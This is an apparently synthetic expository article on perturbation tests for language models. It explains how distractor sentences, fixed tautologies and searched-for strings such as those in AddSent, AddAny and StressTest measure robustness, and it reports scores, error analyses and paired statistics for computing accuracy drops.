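# Synthetic Perturbation Tests for Language Models, from Fixed Phrases and Random Strings to Realistic Distractors

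## What a perturbation test measures

A perturbation test compares a language model's results on a set of inputs with its results on altered versions of the same inputs. The alteration, such as a typo in a question or an irrelevant sentence after it, should not change the correct answer. If accuracy falls, the model's answers depended on something other than the content that determines the correct answer. Researchers have published such tests since at least 2017, first for small systems trained on a single task and later for general-purpose models. The tests differ greatly in how they alter the input.

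### Why a high test score can mislead

The usual way to evaluate a model is to measure its accuracy on examples held out from training. These normally come from the same source as the training examples, so they share its quirks. If a quirk correlates with the right answer, a model can score well by learning the quirk.

The clearest case comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and a sentence about puppies chasing a stick is neutral, since it might or might not be true. To build SNLI, a large NLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis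 for each label. The workers often wrote contradictions by negating something, and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. There is no inference to make without the premise, yet the classifier got 67% of the SNLI test set right, against 34% for always choosing the most common label. They then split the test set into easy items, which this classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

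Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the same thing in a popular fake-news collection in which every genuine article came from one news agency. Even after Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicate articles, a simple classifier scored 0.98 on F1 by learning house style. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On a separate collection of fact-checked claims, the same kind of classifier ranked true and false claims barely better than chance.

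Today's general-purpose models can still answer from familiarity, even though they do not learn a task from one small dataset. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 recent models elementary questions in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but on average they answered only 85.8% of families correctly on all sixteen tries, four for each variant. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different.

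Altering the input breaks the link between a cue and the answer. For example, a model might treat the word "not" as a sign of contradiction. If a tautology containing "not" is added to the hypothesis of an entailment pair, the correct label is still entailment, but the cue now points to contradiction. A model that relies on the cue will tend to change its answer, while one that works out the relation between the sentences should keep it, even though the two might have scored the same on the original pairs. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats this kind of difference in performance as a coarse way to detect shortcuts. That description seems right, because a drop in score shows that the alteration mattered but not whether the model followed a cue, was confused by an odd sentence or had trouble with a longer text.

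### The kinds of alteration

A change is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. For example, misspelling "thanks" as "thakns" in a complaint to an airline is label-preserving when the task is to judge whether the message is positive or negative. Many tests leave the existing words unchanged and only add a distractor, which is text that does not affect the correct answer, such as a remark about the weather after an arithmetic problem. Three kinds of distractor are common.

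| Term | What the tester adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | The same words for every test item | "There are animals outdoors **and true is true**" |
| Random string | Characters chosen at random, such as an invented link or user name | A tweet to an airline that now ends in **@pi9QDK** |
| Realistic distractor | Text of a kind that occurs in real use, often close in topic or form to what matters | **The shopkeeper is 52**, in a problem about the price of six pencils |

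The phrase "and true is true" comes from StressTest, a set of NLI tests introduced in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). The random user name comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). These kinds of perturbation aren't sharply separated. Real tweets end in links and user names, so a random string can be more natural in a tweet than a fixed phrase is in an ordinary sentence.

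### From two scores to a drop

Most of the tests report one of three quantities:

- **Drop in points** = accuracy on original inputs − accuracy on altered inputs
- **Relative drop** = drop in points ÷ accuracy on original inputs
- **Failure rate** = test cases on which the model does not behave as expected ÷ all test cases

CheckList measures the failure rate. When a change preserves the label, the prediction should stay the same, so the tester does not need to know the right answer, and a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes.

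Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. After the tester adds a distractor to each question, it gets 81 right. The item-by-item results look like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 76 | 14 |
| **Wrong before** | 5 | 5 |

Accuracy drops by 90 − 81 = 9 points, a relative drop of 9 ÷ 90 = 10%. At least 19 answers changed: 14 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The true count may be higher, because the model could have given a different wrong answer on any of the five questions it missed both times. The failure rate is therefore at least 19%, more than double the 9-point drop, even though both are calculated from the same 200 answers. A CheckList failure rate should not be compared directly with a drop in accuracy.

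Falls from 90% to 81% and from 30% to 21% are both 9 points, but the relative drops are 10% and 30%. When results cover several tasks, the average relative drop can also differ from the relative drop in average accuracy. If one task falls from 90% to 81% and another from 20% to 10%, the first measure is 30% and the second is 17%. This difference matters when reading the results of NoisyBench, a benchmark that surrounds questions with irrelevant material.

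Is a 9-point drop on 100 questions more than luck? The calculation should use the pairing, since the same questions appear in both runs. Give each question +1 if the answer went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is the drop, 0.09. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the variance for a comparison of this form, which they use to check whether a compressed model has become worse than the original. With *b* answers lost, *c* answers gained and *n* questions, it is

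(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)² = 0.19 − 0.0081 = 0.1819.

Dividing by *n* and taking the square root gives a standard error of √(0.1819/100) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed drop, from about 0.6 to 17.4 points, which just excludes zero. An exact version of McNemar's test uses only the 19 questions where the outcome flipped. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur about 6% of the time, slightly above the conventional 5% threshold, so the drop is barely distinguishable from chance.

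Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions raises the standard error to 4.9 points here and gives an interval that includes zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences because some questions are hard in both runs, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of flips. If the model had lost 9 answers and gained none, the drop would still be 9 points, but the standard error would be 2.9 points and the evidence much stronger. Most papers' two headline accuracies are not enough for this check, because *b* and *c* cannot be calculated from them. A larger test also reduces the standard error, to 1.3 points for 1,000 questions with the original proportions of gains and losses.

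That last figure assumes 1,000 separate questions. Ten altered versions of each of 100 questions provide less information, because a model that answers one version correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tests edits to French inputs, accounts for grouping by resampling whole passages where questions share one.

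Language models add a further source of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of a user who changes one detail in a medical query and receives a different recommendation. One pair of answers cannot show that the detail caused the change. Kübler and colleagues point out that setting the model to always choose its likeliest output does not fully solve the problem, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the system groups requests.

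Random flips go in both directions, so they widen the uncertainty around a drop in accuracy without pushing it up or down on average. They do inflate a failure rate, because it counts every flip as a failure. A second run on the original inputs would show how many answers change without any alteration, and it seems like little extra work.

### When a test is valid

This arithmetic is useful only if the alteration did not change the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) require that a person still judge the stated answer correct for the altered input, and that the altered input be close to the original.

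The obvious way to check the first condition is to ask people. Three annotators labelled altered pairs for Naik and colleagues, and their labels matched the original ones 91% of the time on items ending in "and true is true". People disagree about unaltered NLI pairs at a similar rate, so perfect agreement would be the wrong standard. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which applies typos, padding and paraphrases to existing benchmarks, used a language model as judge and had human experts label a sample of the riskier changes. A change was acceptable if the expected answer stayed the same and no information needed for it was lost. By that criterion, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

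Replacing a word with a synonym can preserve its dictionary meaning and still change what a question tests. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. One question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". A student who had learned Maslow's theory by its name might well hesitate. Across 23 models, the synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average, compared with 1.6 for changes to sentence structure. Some of that difference may come from lost technical terms, but we can't tell how much from the averages alone.

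Closeness is harder to define, and Jia and Liang defined it only loosely. Testers need it to attribute a drop in score to a particular change. If a tester kept the answer "Prague" but wrote an entirely new and harder question, a lower score would not show whether the model is sensitive to irrelevant material. Adding one sentence and changing nothing else easily meets the condition. The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* keep the type of task and its difficulty but may have new answers, so they measure consistency across similar questions instead.

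### Realism and selection

Two properties of added text are often confused: how realistic it is and whether the testers kept it because of its effect. Text is more realistic the more likely it is to come from a user, a document or a search engine. A model-selected distractor is one the testers kept because it made some model fail. Both realistic text and gibberish can be selected or unselected.

Jia and Liang varied both the kind of text they added and how heavily they selected it. Their main method added a grammatical sentence that resembled the question. When they picked one such sentence at random for each item, the average F1 score of four reading systems fell from about 76% to 43%. When they tried up to five sentences from the same pool and kept whichever hurt the system most, the average fell to 31%, so selection alone accounts for the extra 12 points. In a third version, a search procedure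 assembled nonsense strings of English words by repeatedly querying the system under test, and the average fell to 7%. Heavy selection does not explain all of that damage, because the search could also use words from the question. When they limited the same search to common English words, the average fell only to 46%, a slightly smaller drop than one randomly picked sentence resembling the question caused.

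Selecting the worst result lowers even human scores. Human readers scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs, 89.2% with a randomly picked sentence added, and 79.5% under the worst-of-five rule. Much of the drop from 89.2% to 79.5% had little to do with the added sentences. People make occasional mistakes, and keeping only the worst of several attempts makes those mistakes more likely to count.

If we delete the 81 of the 100 questions above whose outcome did not flip, the model gets 14 of the remaining 19 right before the change and 5 after, so accuracy falls from 74% to 26%, a drop of 47 points. Deleting those questions changes neither the model nor the strength of the evidence that it got worse. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip in order to save computing time, but they warn that those items still matter for interpreting the accuracy figures themselves.

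Recent benchmarks often select for model failures on material that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and later also required that three of four people could solve it. Because the questions were chosen to provoke failure, the scores do not estimate how often a model fails on simple requests in general. Questions selected because one model fails them can also reveal weaknesses in others. *SABRE* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to filter its items. That model scored 22.3% on the resulting benchmark, compared with 60% to 90% on five existing ones. The drop is partly due to its role as the filter, but five models that played no part in the filtering also scored below 32%.

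A test can also select a type of change instead of a single item. Romanou and colleagues report the drop in score from the most harmful change in each group. For word-level changes such as typos and split words, that drop averages 6.5 points across six benchmarks for Claude Opus 4.5. This is a reasonable measure of the worst case among the changes they tried, but it will usually be larger than the drop from a change picked in advance.

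## Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Sentence-level distraction tests began with SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. A system answers each question by selecting a stretch of words from its paragraph. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 out of 100 on the dataset's main measure, while people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang doubted that the systems understood what they read. Other researchers had argued that a system could answer many of the questions by finding a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date, near words from the question.

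One of their examples is a paragraph about the oldest quarterbacks to play in a Super Bowl. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system called BiDAF correctly answered John Elway. The researchers then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The new sentence is about a different man, a jersey number instead of an age, and an event that does not exist, but BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

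SQuAD's main measure is F1, calculated here on the words of each answer. Precision is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the system answers "Broncos", precision is 1, recall is ½ and F1 is ⅔, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The same answer scores 0 on exact match, a stricter measure. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system answers "Jeff Dean", it scores 0 on both measures because the two names share no words. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

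### How AddSent builds a distractor

Jia and Liang called their main method AddSent. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same grammatical type in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If nothing changes at this step, the test item stays as it was.
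2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the real one. The researchers had defined 26 types and chosen one false answer for each by hand. The real answer here is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a person, place or organisation, so the false answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
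4. Five crowd workers independently correct the statement. Three more remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer, which leaves at most five.
5. The program adds each remaining sentence to the end of the paragraph in turn, runs the system under test, and keeps the sentence that produces the worst answer.

The first step makes the distractor both harmless and misleading. A statement about NBC's foreign business can be true without affecting the answer about ABC's domestic business, yet it repeats most of the question's words. The researchers read 100 of the cases in which BiDAF failed. In one, the program had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic", so the distractor still contradicted the real answer. Seven other distractors had small grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

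They put the sentence at the end because a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to, and one at the beginning would take the place of the topic sentence.

### Three variants

AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random. It never runs the system under test, so every system gets the same distractor.

AddAny searches for a distracting ten-word string that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common words in a standard collection of English texts. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the one that lowers the system's expected F1 the most. Expected F1 is the average F1 score of all the answers the system considers, weighted by the probability it gives them. The search uses this measure because changing one word often shifts the probabilities slightly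 without changing the top answer. It stops when the top answer shares no words with the correct one, or after six passes through the ten positions, with four extra starting strings added after the third pass. This can require running the system thousands of times for a single question.

AddCommon is the same search without the words from the question.

The researchers ran all four methods on 1,000 SQuAD questions with four systems: BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble of several copies.

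| Method | Added text | Can reuse words from the question | Runs the system to choose the text | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | | | | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | A grammatical sentence | Yes | No | 43.4 |
| AddSent | A grammatical sentence | Yes | Yes, on up to five candidates | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten words in any order | Yes | Yes, up to thousands of times | 6.7 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words in any order | No | Yes, up to thousands of times | 46.1 |

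Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve other published systems that they had not used while developing it, and every system did much worse. Across all sixteen systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With AddOneSent, which does not choose the worst sentence for each system, the average was 46.6, so most of the drop did not depend on that choice.

Systems that scored higher on ordinary SQuAD questions were not much more resistant to distracting sentences. The highest-scoring system, the ReasoNet ensemble, fell from 81.1 to 39.4, a relative drop of 51%. A much simpler baseline, based on logistic regression, fell from 50.4 to 23.2, or 54%. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader had the smallest relative drops, about 41%. Jia and Liang suggest that its design makes it better at linking distant parts of a paragraph, and so at gathering all the evidence for the real answer, but they did not test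 this.

### How people did

To check whether the distractors were simply confusing, the researchers gave people the same test. They showed each paragraph and question to three crowd workers and used the majority answer.

Human scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 under AddOneSent and to 79.5 under AddSent. AddSent counts the worst answer across up to five added sentences, so its score also reflects ordinary mistakes. Even if the added sentences had no effect, five groups of readers who each got 92.6% of questions right, with independent mistakes, would all answer a given question correctly only about 68% of the time (0.926⁵), by a rough calculation. The actual score was higher, probably because different readers tend to miss the same hard questions and because some questions had fewer than five approved sentences.

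The wrong answers also suggest that the distractors did not cause most of the human errors. When people got a question right at first and wrong under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four systems.

Under AddOneSent, the fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points and the four systems lost about 32.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

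Jia and Liang argue that AddSent exposes overstability, in which a model treats two inputs as the same even though they mean different things. Researchers had already found the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in image recognition models, whose answers can change when a photograph is altered in ways a person cannot see. Jia and Liang illustrate overstability with two sentences, one about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and the other about someone called Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. A person sees at once that the second sentence does not help answer a question about Tesla.

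"Overstable" describes how a model compares sentences with the question. The term can be confusing because the model's answer does change under AddSent. If a sentence with "NBC" in place of "ABC" seems to match the question just as well, the model may take its answer from that added sentence.

The pattern of successes and failures fits this account. BiDAF's ensemble kept its correct answer more often when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. The question and the original paragraph shared a four-word sequence in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. Short questions were also easier, with those of eight words or fewer making up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures. AddSent always changes at least one word, which in a short question may remove most of the resemblance between the question and the added sentence.

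A near match with the question is unlikely to explain the AddCommon results. Ten common words chosen without using the question still lowered the four systems' scores by about 30 points, which looks more like oversensitivity.

Overstability and oversensitivity may need different remedies. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, illustrate both with a passage in which Philadelphia was America's largest city in the 1780s and New York has been the largest since the 1790s. An overstable model still answers New York when asked for the largest city in Canada. An oversensitive model switches from New York to Philadelphia when the question about America says "the nineties of the 18th century" instead of "the 1790s". Zhou, Huang and Zhu trace part of the problem to word vectors, in which "America" and "Canada" are close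 together while the two ways of naming the decade can be far apart.

In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence that training against oversensitivity does little to reduce overstability. They trained BERT while making small changes to its word vectors, chosen to disturb its predictions as much as possible. This raised its F1 from 91.4 to 92.4 on ordinary SQuAD and from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 30.4 points to 28.9.

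### Gibberish works on the system it was made for

From the start, these tests used distractors that resembled the question, but the largest drop came from AddAny's heavily selected gibberish. Jia and Liang also tested the text chosen to defeat one system on the other three, which shows how much of the effect was specific to the target.

| | System used to choose the text | Other three systems |
|---|---|---|
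| AddSent sentences | 31.3 | 36.1 |
| AddAny strings | 6.7 | 51.0 |

*Average F1; the last column is the mean of the twelve pairings of a target with a different system.*

AddAny lowered the targeted system's score more than AddSent did, but its strings transferred less well to other systems. A string that reduced one system's score nearly to zero left the others at about 51, while an AddSent sentence that fooled one system usually fooled the rest. Even the single and ensemble versions of the same system often reacted differently to an AddAny string. AddAny seems to have exploited peculiarities of particular systems, and AddSent a weakness that they shared.

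Later results show the same pattern. In *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared methods of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task, and used ready-made AddSent and AddAny test sets among their checks. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model of the same general design as BERT, scored 92.4 on ordinary SQuAD, 77.7 on AddSent and 90.7 on AddAny with all of its parameters fine-tuned. OPT-13B, a larger text-generating model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, scored 78.6, 63.7 and 77.3. Both models lost almost 15 points on AddSent's sentences but less than 2 on AddAny's gibberish. Strings left over from earlier searches are now a weak test, though a new search aimed at these models might lower their scores further.

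### How later models fare

AddSent still lowers scores in the newest results, though by much less than in 2017. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) tests two sizes of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. They have 14 million and 110 million parameters, both tiny by current standards.

| Model | Source | Measure | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | Drop in points |
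|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen systems | Jia and Liang | F1 | 75.4 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| BERT | Yang and colleagues | F1 | 91.4 | 61.0 | 30.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Liu and colleagues | F1 | 92.4 | 77.7 | 14.7 |
| OPT-13B | Liu and colleagues | F1 | 78.6 | 63.7 | 14.9 |
| ELECTRA-small | Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh | Exact match | 78.2 | 54.0 | 24.2 |
| ELECTRA-base | Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh | Exact match | 85.5 | 68.9 | 16.6 |

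The rows are only roughly comparable. The ELECTRA results use exact match, and one of the paper's breakdowns covers 3,560 items, compared with the 1,000 questions Jia and Liang used. The researchers therefore seem to have scored each version of a question separately instead of keeping only the worst one, which is a milder test. Further training on AddSent examples raised the larger ELECTRA model's score to 88.4 or more, but Jia and Liang had already found that such training can teach a system to ignore one particular pattern of distractor.

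The 2026 paper also sorts the smaller model's errors by type. Only 20.7% were answers taken from a distractor, and another 30.6% were partly right, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos". This is compatible with the earlier figure of 96.6%, because Jia and Liang counted only questions that the systems had answered correctly before the change, while the new count includes questions that the model would have missed anyway. The new count also implies an accuracy of 41%, but the main results give 54% for the same model, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

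Evidence on larger models is less direct. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, describes their scores on adversarial question answering as "substantially lower" than on ordinary questions, both before and after the final stages of training. That description covers both Jia and Liang's test and a second set of adversarial questions, so it does not show how much the added sentences alone lowered the scores.

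*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) adds distractors to questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The distractors are invented paragraphs that lay out an alternative chain of reasoning. With two of these paragraphs, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9, and with four it fell from 91.1 to 77.0. The test used only 250 examples because of its cost, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

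*Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that distractors from fixed templates or retrieved documents have limited effect on more recent models. The fake paragraphs in the GPT-4 test were made to fit each question, which may be why they still worked. Wang and colleagues use a search guided by the model's own behaviour to generate coherent but irrelevant text, combining AddAny's strategy with AddSent's readable text.

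## StressTest and the phrase "and true is true"

AddSent relies on the fact that adding a sentence about a different person or event to a SQuAD passage does not change the answer to the question. In NLI, the answer is the relation between two sentences, and new content can easily change it. A premise about dogs running through a field entails "There are animals outdoors", but it does not entail "There are animals outdoors and the cats are asleep". Naik and colleagues gave this as one reason not to apply Jia and Liang's method to NLI. Another was that a lower score on AddSent does not show which weakness caused it. In StressTest, they instead added statements that are true regardless of the premise, and based each test on a kind of mistake that an NLI model had already made.

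### The errors behind the tests

The mistakes came from MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from ten genres of English. Its development set has two halves, one from the same genres as the training data ("matched") and one from other genres ("mismatched"). Results on the two halves were similar, so the figures below are for the matched half unless stated otherwise.

Naik and colleagues studied a model by Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal, the best of its type on MultiNLI. It was a sentence encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length and then compares the two lists. They sampled 100 of its errors and sorted them by likely cause:

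| Likely cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29% |
| Negation | 13% |
| Missing real-world knowledge | 12% |
| Ambiguous even to people | 6% |
| Antonyms | 5% |
| Numbers | 4% |
| Length mismatch | 3% |
| Spelling or grammar | 3% |
| No visible cause | 26% |

In the word-overlap errors, the model tended to predict entailment when the sentences shared many words, even if they were unrelated, and neutral when they shared very few, even if the premise entailed the hypothesis. In the negation errors, a word such as "no" or "not" led it to predict contradiction. For example, it predicted contradiction for the premise that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* was dwindling and the hypothesis that people no longer attended it enthusiastically.

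The length-mismatch category received its own test even though it was based on about three errors, in which a premise much longer than the hypothesis seemed to distract the model.

StressTest has six tests in three classes. The two competence tests require a skill, such as recognising that "I hate the Cinderella story" contradicts "I love the Cinderella story", or comparing quantities. The noise test misspells one word of the hypothesis. The three distraction tests add a fixed phrase to one of the sentences and change nothing else. In an example from Naik and colleagues, the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and the original hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent":

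| Test | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Unchanged | The country's history has been turbulent **and true is true**. |
| Negation | Unchanged | The country's history has been turbulent **and false is not true**. |
| Length mismatch | The original, followed by **and true is true** five times | Unchanged |

The name "word overlap" is slightly misleading, because the test lowers the overlap between the sentences by adding words that rarely occur in the premise. It can show that a model predicts neutral when overlap is low, but not that it predicts entailment when overlap is high.

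### Why a tautology keeps the label

A tautology is a statement that is true in every possible situation. Joining one to a sentence with "and" does not change when that sentence is true. If *p* is the premise, *h* the hypothesis and *T* a tautology, then *p* ∧ *T* is equivalent to *p*, and *h* ∧ *T* is equivalent to *h*. All three labels therefore survive an addition to the hypothesis:

- **Entailment:** if *h* is true whenever *p* is, then so is *h* ∧ *T*, because *T* is always true.
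- **Contradiction:** if *h* is false whenever *p* is true, then so is *h* ∧ *T*, because a conjunction with a false part is false.
- **Neutral:** if *p* leaves *h* open, it leaves *h* ∧ *T* open too, because *T* settles nothing.

The tester can thus reuse the original labels. For a tautology *a*, accuracy on the test is

Adv(*a*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ 1[*f*(*p*, *h*, *a*) = *c*],

where *D* is the set of pairs, *f* gives the model's answer after the addition, *c* is the original label, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

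Logic guarantees that the label stays the same only if the reader treats the sentences as logical formulas. In conversation, people expect each remark to have a point, and "and true is true" has none. Even so, the annotators' labels matched the original ones on 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length-mismatch pairs. Naik and colleagues gave no figure for the negation test, which produced the largest drops in model accuracy.

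### What happened to the models

Naik and colleagues tested four strong sentence encoders and two simple baselines. Guessing at random would give 33%.

| Model | Original | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
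| BiLSTM (baseline) | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| CBOW (baseline) | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |
| **Average drop in points** | | **17.2** | **23.3** | **17.7** |

The model with the highest original accuracy lost the most on all three tests, partly because Naik and colleagues had chosen which tests to build based on its errors. The model by Chen and colleagues was almost as accurate on the original pairs and held up best. It has a gating mechanism that gives some words more weight than others. Naik and colleagues suggest that this helped it focus on the relevant part of a sentence, but they did not test this by removing the mechanism. The BiLSTM, a simple network that reads each sentence in both directions, came second on word overlap and negation, ahead of more elaborate systems.

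### The negation test did not show a negation problem

If the models had learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, adding "and false is not true" should turn correct answers into false contradictions. Naik and colleagues found that false neutral answers increased in every model, but the models labeled no more entailment or neutral pairs as contradictions than before.

Their explanation is that low word overlap pushed the models towards neutral. "And false is not true" adds "false", "is" and "true" as well as "not", and few premises contain those words. The word-overlap test is a rough control because its phrase contains no negation. The models still lost 17 points on average on that test, so at most about 6 of the 23 points they lost on the negation test came from switching to a longer phrase that contains "false" and "not".

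Chen and colleagues' model made errors on the word-overlap test that fit this explanation well. False neutrals rose from 32.9% to 84.7% of its errors. Multiplying these shares by the error rates shows that false neutrals rose from about 9% to 35% of all pairs, while all other errors fell from 18% to 6%. The phrase made the model much more likely to answer neutral, which corrected some old mistakes but created many more new ones.

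A shift towards neutral accounts for only about half of the drop in accuracy of Nie and Bansal's model. By the same calculation, its false neutrals rose from 9% of all pairs to 23%, and its other errors rose from 17% to 30%.

The antonym test supports the word-overlap explanation with the opposite case, very high overlap. The two sentences in each pair differ by only one word, and about 86% of the models' errors were false entailments. Nie and Bansal's model recognised only 15.1% of these contradictions.

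A test of whether a model understands negation needs pairs in which the negation affects the answer. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) describes a controlled test of this kind, in which a model must say whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given an assumption, and "did not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Of seven small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85% on every part. The other four stayed below 60% when the assumption and the statement were about different events. Deciding whether a negated sentence is relevant seems to be harder for these models than working out what the negation means.

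### Retraining on the phrase

If a model fails because it has never seen "and false is not true", training on that phrase should help. Naik and colleagues copied every training pair, added the phrase to the copy's hypothesis, and retrained two models on the old and new pairs together. They tested both models on unmodified pairs, on pairs with the phrase from training, and on pairs with a new tautology, "green is not red".

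| Test | BiLSTM before | BiLSTM after | Nie and Bansal before | Nie and Bansal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 70.2 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| "and false is not true" | 51.4 | 68.9 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| "green is not red" | – | 49.0 | – | 49.9 |

The BiLSTM recovered almost completely on the phrase used in retraining but scored only 49.0% on the new one, slightly less than it had scored on the old phrase before retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore only that one phrase, even though the training data contained hundreds of thousands of examples of a true but irrelevant addition. Nie and Bansal's model gained about 10 points on the phrase used in retraining and lost almost 8 on the original pairs.

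A high score on a test that uses a published fixed phrase is weak evidence that a model can ignore distractions in general, because the phrase may have been in the model's training data. This concern has grown as later benchmarks have reused the same wording.

### Three outcomes of a small dose

A year later, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned retraining into a way of diagnosing why a model fails. They took a model trained on ordinary data and fine-tuned it on a small number of altered examples, from a handful up to 1,000. Training stopped once accuracy on the original development set had not improved for five rounds. They then compared scores on original and altered test items before and after. The comparison has three clear outcomes:

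| Original score | Altered score | What Liu and colleagues infer | Where they saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Rises almost to the original score | The training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Stays high | Stays low | The model has a more basic weakness | Length mismatch, spelling errors |
| Falls | May or may not rise | The altered data conflict with the original data in some way | Numerical reasoning, SQuAD distractors |

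For NLI, Liu and colleagues used two models, ESIM and decomposable attention. One hundred examples, less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, closed over 90% of ESIM's performance gap on both word overlap and negation without lowering its original accuracy much. They conclude that these tests reveal an easily fixed omission in the training data rather than an inability to handle meaning.

The earlier retraining experiment makes that conclusion less secure. Liu and colleagues measured recovery on the same phrase they used for fine-tuning. The BiLSTM also recovered on the phrase it was retrained on, but then failed on "green is not red". A hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to ignore one particular ending without teaching it to ignore irrelevant statements in general. Fine-tuning on several tautologies and testing on others would distinguish between these possibilities. The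 recovery figures are also slightly inflated because, for each number of examples, the researchers reported the training setting that scored best on the altered items.

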